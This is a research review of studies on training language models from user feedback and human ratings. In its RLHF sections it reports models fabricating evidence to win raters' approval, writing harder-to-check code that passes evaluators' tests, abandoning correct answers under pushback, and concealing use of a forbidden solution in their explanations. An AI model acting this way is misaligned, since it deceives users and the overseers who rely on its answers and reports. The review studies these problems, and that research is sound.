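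The full search produced 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative remarks for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,448 examples that had received praise. An annotator preferred the largest fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 77% of the time. But the original had only been pretrained, so almost any examples of conversation might have helped. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback, since a model trained on random conversations beat the original in 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers.

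### Evidence that the signal is noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection of conversations in which people used GPT models for everyday tasks. They focused on complaints, partly because some LMSYS users praised models for complying with harmful requests.

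For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. When a reward model was given the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases. When it was given only the original request, it preferred that answer in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases.

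Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to give these new answers in response to the original requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
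|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers where users complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, training on users' complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench. Training on LMSYS conversations caused a similar fall on WildBench and improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna.

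Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, fine-tuning on the improved answer teaches the model to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta. With factual requests, similar training could teach a model to add details it has no basis for.

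Some of the noise may also have come from GPT-4o-mini, which was used to find the complaints. In conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback. A separate breakdown gives a precision of 30% for negative feedback, so many of the "complaints" used in training may have been ordinary messages. Neither benchmark was designed to test factuality, so the results don't show whether the models' answers became more accurate.

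### A reply based on planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback improves answers but that LLM judges often miss the improvement. To test this on answers with known errors, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error. Gemini reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short remark, in the style of a user, explaining how to fix each error.

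A model then revised each faulty answer with and without the remark. The large model was Gemini 3 Flash again, and the small one was Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the issue. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 examples from real conversations:

| Issues resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
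| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper's main text and tables give different figures for the small model's results on planted errors. This report's table uses the figures from the main text, while the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The gain is more than 30 points in both cases.

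Vaguer remarks helped less. According to the paper's tables, the small model resolved 65.9% of planted errors when the remark only identified the problem, and 59.5% when it only said that the answer was wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the remark. On real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one with feedback in 32.5%, much like the reward model in the earlier study. That would be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which, according to the checker, only the revision with feedback had fixed it:

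| Cases where only feedback led to a fix | Number | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, large model | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations, small model | 274 | 54% |

Style may explain many of these choices. One revision of the lighthouse answer might correct the year from 1887 to 1878 and change nothing else, while another might keep the wrong year but add clear headings and some local history. A judge that overlooks the year could easily prefer the second. When the researchers had a model classify the changes, feedback raised the ratio of content corrections to style changes.

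They also suggest that feedback contains information the models lack, reporting that Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate at judging errors it couldn't fix without feedback (72.2%) than those it could (87.7%). But when a planted error was the only difference between two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred o3's original to the faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Its failures there are too rare to explain the 93 planted errors it missed in the large model's revisions, which suggests that other differences between the answers hid errors it could otherwise recognise.

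The problem also varies between models. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time.

### Weaknesses in the reply

The feedback on the planted errors was unusually good because the model that made each error also wrote the remark, so it knew exactly what was wrong. Real users may misidentify the problem or describe it unclearly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants imitate users poorly. When users were simulated with a model trained for that purpose, GPT-4o's performance in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

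The checker also measured whether a revision addressed the feedback, not whether it was true. With planted errors, a revision that addresses the feedback is usually also true, and people confirmed that 92.2% of a sample of 64 altered answers were wrong. In real conversations, the user can be wrong, so a revision can address the feedback and be false. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a lighthouse opened in 1878, and the user replies, "No, it was 1887." A revision that changes the year to 1887 counts as a success, and one that keeps 1878 counts as a failure. If the judge then prefers 1878, the study counts that as the judge's error, although the judge was right.

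People often disagreed with the checker on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. If a person and the checker each approved 70% of revisions, they would agree on 58% by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean that they agreed on about 92%, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean about 68%.

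This makes the judge's 34% and 54% scores on real conversations unreliable, because the checker determined which revision counted as right. Suppose both of the large model's revisions were good in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the checker wrongly rejected 10% of good revisions. In about 63 cases, it would approve the revision with feedback and reject the equally good one without it. Those would be more than a quarter of the 215 cases counted as having one right choice. The researchers call the measure an approximation for real conversations, and the evidence from planted errors is much stronger.

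The reply also concerns revisions of single answers, not trained models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the findings to apply to training, but bias in LLM judges doesn't fully explain why the earlier study's models did worse on WildBench, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same judging instructions and usually gave higher MT-Bench scores to models trained on answers that used the complaints.

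A better explanation may be that many remarks are useful only to the person who wrote them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each real remark would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It classified only 47.9% as relevant to all users, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the 165 classifications they checked. The study gives the pasta complaint as an example of feedback that shouldn't shape everyone's answers. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out such remarks. Feedback could therefore improve the answer for the user who gave it, as the reply found, while making a model trained on it worse for other people.

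### Training on the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' remarks without first having another model rewrite the answers. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each word of an answer with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for each word is:

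signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the model first gave "1887" a probability of 0.60, but would have given it 0.15 after reading "No, that is the wrong year". The signal is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.39. The words "The lighthouse opened in" would have about the same probability either way, so training would barely change them. The signal locates the error much as RLHF-V's corrections do, but without anyone marking the passage. If the user's next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero for every word.

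The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with established answers on many subjects, was the closest they came to a test of factuality. Qwen3-8B improved on it from 62.5 to 63.3, while the other three models changed by no more than 0.3 points. When trained on randomly selected conversations instead, Qwen3-8B scored 62.4. The training therefore did little or no harm to the models' knowledge, but the results don't clearly show that users' corrections made them more factual.

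A better test would check answers against the documents they should be based on. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2024), in *Learning from Implicit User Feedback, Emotions and Demographic Information*, created a dataset called FEDI for this kind of experiment because the effect of such feedback on factual consistency was unknown. According to *FEDI Dataset* (2024), it contains 1,988 dialogues without feedback and 1,716 with feedback, each in four versions. Researchers can use it to compare models trained with and without feedback and measure grounding directly.

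Signals taken from users' replies can also have side effects. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot that used the length of users' replies as a sign of quality had a 12-point lead over the original in annotators' judgements. But signals that encouraged longer conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages.

### When the user is wrong

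A model that always accepts corrections will also accept false ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when a user objected without giving a reason. The objections made models abandon some right answers and correct some wrong ones. The overall effect on accuracy is:

change = share wrong × correction rate − share right × caving rate

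The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the caving rate is the share of right answers that it abandons. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it corrects 40% of its 200 wrong answers, it gains 80 right answers, but it loses the same number if it abandons 10% of its 800 right ones. The more accurate a model is, the lower its caving rate must be for objections to help overall.

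The effect of objections depended heavily on the length allowed for the reply. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to respond, objections left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The extra space may have let the model work through the question again. That should help most with problems it can solve by reasoning, and less with obscure facts, for which it may have nothing to reason from.

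These results cover objections that don't suggest another answer. A user who insists on 1887 also gives the model a specific false answer to repeat, and training on that remark could spread the mistake to other users. In the method that compares word probabilities, a model that accepted the user's answer would give the correct one, 1878, a lower probability after the message, so training would make it less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Honest mistakes like this user's pose the same problem.

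Even a model that disagrees with a false claim may not correct the user's belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined models' responses to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When the models disagreed, they tended to do so indirectly and to mix in some agreement. A study with 300 people found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct misconceptions. A user who misses the disagreement might thank the chatbot and keep believing the false claim, so the chat log would contain praise for an answer the user had misunderstood.

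## Experiments in which raters were persuaded by false answers

When someone thanks a chatbot for a false answer, the chat log gains one misleading signal. Training on many people's approval is riskier because the model may learn what makes false answers convincing. Williams and colleagues observed this with simulated users, and the April 2025 update to ChatGPT suggested that real users' approval could also train a model to behave badly.

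In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the group behind RLFH) tested the idea on people. They asked participants to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers, and compared how often the model was right with how often participants judged it to be right.

### The tasks and the evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues had the model choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answers. The second task used programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

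Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study averaged only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. It correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

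The evaluators were qualified and had reason to be careful. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the means to run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model they were judging. Wen and colleagues had screened out applicants who blindly agreed with the model.

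### Higher approval without higher accuracy

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often:

| Measure | Questions, debate reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

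The last row covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the models failed. After the model was trained with the debate reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

An invented set of 100 answers shows how approval can rise while accuracy stays the same:

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
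|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 32 | 32 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22 | 33 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 28 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 54% | 65% |
| Mistaken judgements | 40% | 51% |

Before training, 32 of the 54 approved answers were right (59%). Afterwards, 32 of 65 were right (49%). Anyone relying on the approved answers would therefore be worse off after training, although a developer who measured only approval would report an 11-point improvement.

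Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. Those judging answers about passages used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the starting model's, and their evidence was more convincing. The starting model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. Both models fabricated evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its wrong answer with fabricated statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing.

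The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

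### Objections to the experiment

Most people would need about fifteen minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but evaluators had only three. Wen and colleagues defend the limit by saying that earlier studies used similar ones, and that much of the feedback companies rely on comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a comparison. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why evaluators got worse. More time might still have reduced the difference, since evaluators could have checked more of the evidence.

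The models were small, and the questions were often too hard for them. A stronger model could get more of its reward from correct answers, which would weaken the incentive to make wrong answers convincing. But its remaining errors might be harder to notice. Wen and colleagues expect the problem to matter more as models improve, though they did not test larger models.

The most serious objection is that the training gave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages short. They estimated that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't distinguish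 a real quotation from an invented one. Accuracy with the Chatbot Arena reward was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Chandna and colleagues also found, using the original setup, that reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model or its instructions.

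According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. They also pointed out that the judges in the earlier debate study hadn't seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this choice, and that those judges had other help checking the arguments.

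The critique casts doubt on the claim that standard RLHF produced the trained model's false answers, but not on the finding that people accepted more of them. The experiment is weak evidence about a well-built system that answers from a document, because such a system would have the document during training. It is more relevant to questions that neither the model nor the reward model can check, such as when an obscure lighthouse opened, if nobody has supplied the harbour log.

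The programming result is probably sounder, although the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and only ten people judged the programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations, and their model was only slightly larger than the original, so their work doesn't settle whether RLHF makes much stronger models more misleading to people. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had co-written the study in which models falsely claimed to have booked flights.

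### Confident wording

RLHF changed several features of the answers at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone by giving several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

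The researchers also marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found errors. Grounding errors here are statements that misrepresent information in the prompt.

| Tone of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Grounding errors, crowdworkers | Grounding errors, researchers |
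|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. A developer using the crowdworkers' figures would conclude that an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

The figures are approximate because the researchers marked only about 60 answers for each of five styles and knew what they were testing for. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. Judging by their pay rates, though, they typically spent no more than about three minutes on a pair of answers, and in that time they also had to look for several other kinds of error.

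In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues examined which errors lowered people's overall quality scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and factual and grounding errors lowered them much less. Scores also correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68). A reward model trained on such scores could therefore favour confident wording, even if nobody intended this.

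Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is only suggestive because the models differed in many other ways.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make WebGPT's mistakes seem authoritative. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous search assistants and chose the better one. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations, which suggests that Nakano and colleagues had reason to worry.

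Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. They added the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations to the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the study's scale would have a 57.1% chance of winning if the advantage was in supporting citations and 56.8% if it was in irrelevant ones. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

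Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been longer or more thorough, and the language model may have misclassified some pages. A controlled test would show people the same answer with either its original links or irrelevant ones. The finding is still worrying for anyone who trains on such votes, because adding links is much easier than finding evidence. Search Arena's voters, unlike WebGPT's raters, didn't have to compare each claim with its evidence.

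### Small errors and warnings

A false answer can also escape notice because most of it is true. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 had written a true version of each answer, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. Each person saw only one version. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, the true answer was white, the minor hallucination was "pale violet" and the major one was neon green, with an added story about a secret kept by space agencies.

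About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information:

| Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average accuracy rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped without making people more suspicious of true answers, but they still missed more than two-thirds of the minor hallucinations. People could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning made them dislike false answers more often but not like them less often, and across both groups, people liked 52% of the answers with minor hallucinations. A developer who collected only likes would therefore have seen almost no benefit from the warning.

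People notice major errors more easily than minor ones, so removing the errors they report tends to leave the minor ones. Suppose a model produces 50 answers with minor hallucinations and 50 with major ones, and raters detect them at the same rates as raters who weren't warned. If the developer removes every error they catch, about 37 minor and 26 major errors remain. Minor errors now make up 59% of the total instead of 50%, so the next group of raters will have a harder task.

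Nahar and colleagues deliberately produced the hallucinations with a model that is now old, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary errors by current models. The difference between minor and major hallucinations is more likely to hold for those errors. It is also consistent with the summaries described earlier, where annotators overlooked small additions that the source didn't support.

### Better raters and more time

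Expert raters can find many more errors than crowdworkers. On the answers written without a special tone, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors nearly five times as often as the crowdworkers did. But experience with a task doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python well and still misjudged 45.7% of the trained model's programs.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied several ways to improve fact-checking. They asked crowdworkers to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers treated the verdicts of a separate group of high-quality raters as correct. These verdicts are more reliable than ordinary ratings but can still be wrong.

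Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

In a later round, after many of the crowdworkers had gained practice, individual raters without assistance were right 82.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but extra time may have contributed too. People took about 2.4 minutes per rating in the first round and 4.6 minutes in the later one, although the later average includes people who also had assistance to read. A proper test of the effect of time would randomly assign equally experienced raters to different time limits.

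### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was 87.7% accurate overall, which was better than the crowdworkers. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between its verdicts as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

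Those 280 sentences are a good test of assistance, because the assistant is often wrong. Separate groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of its output:

| Shown to raters | Raters' accuracy when AI verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when AI verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help | No significant gain |

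(The two figures for raters without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%, perhaps because some sentences received more ratings than others.)

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but misled raters when it was wrong, even though the instructions warned them that the assistant could be mistaken. If the assistant finds the tourist leaflet and declares that 1887 is accurate, a rater may agree, whereas a rater who sees only the leaflet's sentence still has to decide whether to trust the leaflet.

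Showing people a verdict without reasons or a confidence score didn't significantly mislead them, but it didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy either. Jain and colleagues also tried showing one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This seemed to stop people from relying too heavily on the AI, but it didn't help them even when the AI's verdict was right.

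People and the AI fact-checker can also divide the work. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people could see the search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

The evidence may not account for all of the last two points of that gain. The raters without assistance took part in the first round, while those shown evidence took part later and included some who had already practised. When practised raters worked without assistance, the combined system reached 90.3%. In that final round, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate than those working alone.

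These sentences also came from ordinary Gemini answers, not from a model that had learned to persuade raters. Search results would probably expose an invented statistic of the kind Wen and colleagues saw, but they might not expose a real quotation chosen to mislead. Researchers could test this by giving raters search results along with answers from before and after RLHF, then checking whether the raters still accept more of the false answers from after RLHF.

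## Explanations trained on human judgements

Jain and colleagues tested whether an AI's reasoning helped raters judge a sentence correctly. Asking raters how good the reasoning seems is easier, but a single rating can mix up three goals: an explanation that people like, one that helps them judge the answer correctly, and one that faithfully reports what determined the answer.

Suppose the chatbot takes 1887 from the misprinted leaflet and adds, "Local fishermen paid for the lamp and lit it in March 1887." Readers may like the detail, but it makes them more likely to accept the wrong year, and the chatbot didn't use it to arrive at that year. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. If the chatbot answers "1878" from pretraining and adds that the harbour log gives this year, a reader can confirm it in the log, even though the chatbot never used it.

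### Using a forbidden cue

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two tests in which they could check what had influenced an answer. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the first test, Math Book, the prompt contained three algebra problems and solutions to two of them. They told the model to solve one of those two without using the solutions. In the second, BiasQA, they told it to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes.

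To find out whether the forbidden cue mattered, the researchers ran the model again after replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In one problem, a man takes five tablets, one every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long they last. Without the solution, it multiplied 15 by 5 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it gave the expected answer, 60 minutes. It listed the time of each tablet much as the solution did but never mentioned the solution, so a reader would think it had simply done the arithmetic.

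Across 254 problems, having the solution raised the model's accuracy from 56.7% to 74.8%, but only 1.6% of its explanations acknowledged using it.

### What the reward model can't see

A reward model sees the prompt and the response, but not how the model arrived at the response. These invented scores show the problem, along with the remedy that Ferreira and colleagues tried:

| Response | Score from the text alone | Score with a disclaimer |
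|---|---|---|
| Right, used the solution and says so | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right, used the solution but doesn't say so | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Right, worked out without the solution | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, worked out without the solution | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The second and third responses can look identical, so the reward model gives them the same score. It penalises only the first, which openly breaks the instruction. Training on these scores encourages the language model to use the solution and leave it out of the explanation. A human rater who saw the same text would also struggle to tell the second and third responses apart.

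As a remedy, the researchers added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the reward model scored it. In the simple version, they added this disclaimer whenever removing the cue changed the answer. In the selective version, they added it only if the answer was right (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it. Neither version requires retraining the reward model, but the selective version requires the developer to know the right answer or the stereotype in advance.

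Llama wrote ten responses to each prompt, an existing reward model rather than a person ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the highest and lowest. They used two reward models from the Skywork series but don't state how much of the preference data behind these models came from people. They also used an LLM judge to identify explanations that acknowledged the cue. When they checked 100 responses by hand, the judge was right on 95% for Math Book but only 79% for BiasQA.

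### How the disclaimer changed the results

The table gives the results for the larger reward model. The first and third rows show how much the cue changed the model's answers, in percentage points.

| Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary reward | Simple disclaimer | Selective disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book: accuracy gained from the solution | 18.1 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.6 |
| Math Book: explanations acknowledging the solution | 1.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
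| BiasQA: increase in stereotyped answers from the profession | 4.8 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| BiasQA: explanations acknowledging a stereotype | 26.3% | 25.8% | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model rely more on both cues, with little or no increase in acknowledgements. The pattern was similar in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered both tests, both reward models and two ways of generating answers. Both disclaimers reduced the model's reliance on the profession, but only the selective one reduced its reliance on the solution.

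The disclaimers also helped when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. With the ordinary reward, the chosen answers were right 93.6% of the time when the solution was available and 78.6% when it wasn't. The selective disclaimer closed 41% of that gap, and 71% of the equivalent gap in BiasQA. The simple disclaimer closed 9% and 32%. Adding a disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from identifying which responses depended on the cue.

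Ferreira and colleagues also counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was right or stereotyped only when the cue was present and the explanation didn't acknowledge the cue. In BiasQA, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the ordinary reward, but was 12.3% with the selective disclaimer. Some of these cases are probably chance, because small changes to a prompt can change an answer for unrelated reasons. Before DPO, at least 13.7% of answers changed to the stereotype when the profession was included, but the overall rate of stereotyped answers rose by only 4.8 points, so about 9% or more must have changed in the opposite direction. The gaps in the table are more reliable because chance changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

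The disclaimers mostly discouraged the model from using the cue and did much less to make it admit when it had. Even with the selective disclaimer, only 2.9% of Math Book explanations acknowledged the solution. This isn't surprising, because a response received the same disclaimer whether or not it admitted using the cue, so the model had no added incentive to admit it.

The method also depends on knowing which cue to remove. That was easy in these tests, but an ordinary question may have dozens of possible influences and no obvious way to remove one without changing the question.

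### Choosing explanations that people accept

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 questions with the right answers and had it write five explanations for each question. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation was acceptable, and the researchers trained a filter to predict these judgements.

On commonsense questions, all three workers accepted the filter's choice 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the explanation GPT-3 considered most probable. The filter could have done better, since 82% of the questions had at least one explanation that all three accepted. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the filter raised acceptance from 32.0% to 38.7%. When new workers rated the same explanations, acceptance rose from 31.6% to 35.0%, about half the earlier gain.

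Acceptable explanations weren't always more accurate. When the filter selected a different explanation from GPT-3's default, raters found that the selected one added more information and supported the answer better. But they also found it less grammatical and, on the commonsense questions, less factual. Across all the explanations, the correlation between acceptability and factuality was only 0.17.

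The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people judge answers, and it couldn't have tested whether they helped people catch mistakes, because GPT-3 was always explaining the right answer. The explanations also didn't faithfully reflect how GPT-3 would have answered. It could justify answers it wouldn't have chosen as well as ones it would have, and Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using its explanations in real products until researchers understood why.

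### Rewarding explanations that help people answer

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu et al., 2023) measured how useful a model's explanations were by having people answer a yes/no question, read an explanation and answer again. An explanation counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the person was right both times, the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped.

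They then trained the model, T5-large, to write more useful explanations. Testing every explanation on people during training would have cost too much, so they used two smaller language models instead. One answered several related questions without the explanation, and the other answered them with it. On each question, the explanation scored 1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if both answers were right, and −1 if the model that saw it answered wrongly. The reward was the most common score across the related questions. This reward predicted the explanation's effect on people only weakly, with an association of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

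People took part again after training, when the researchers tested the new explanations on them:

| Effect of the explanation on people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Right before and after reading it | 40.82% | 42.79% |
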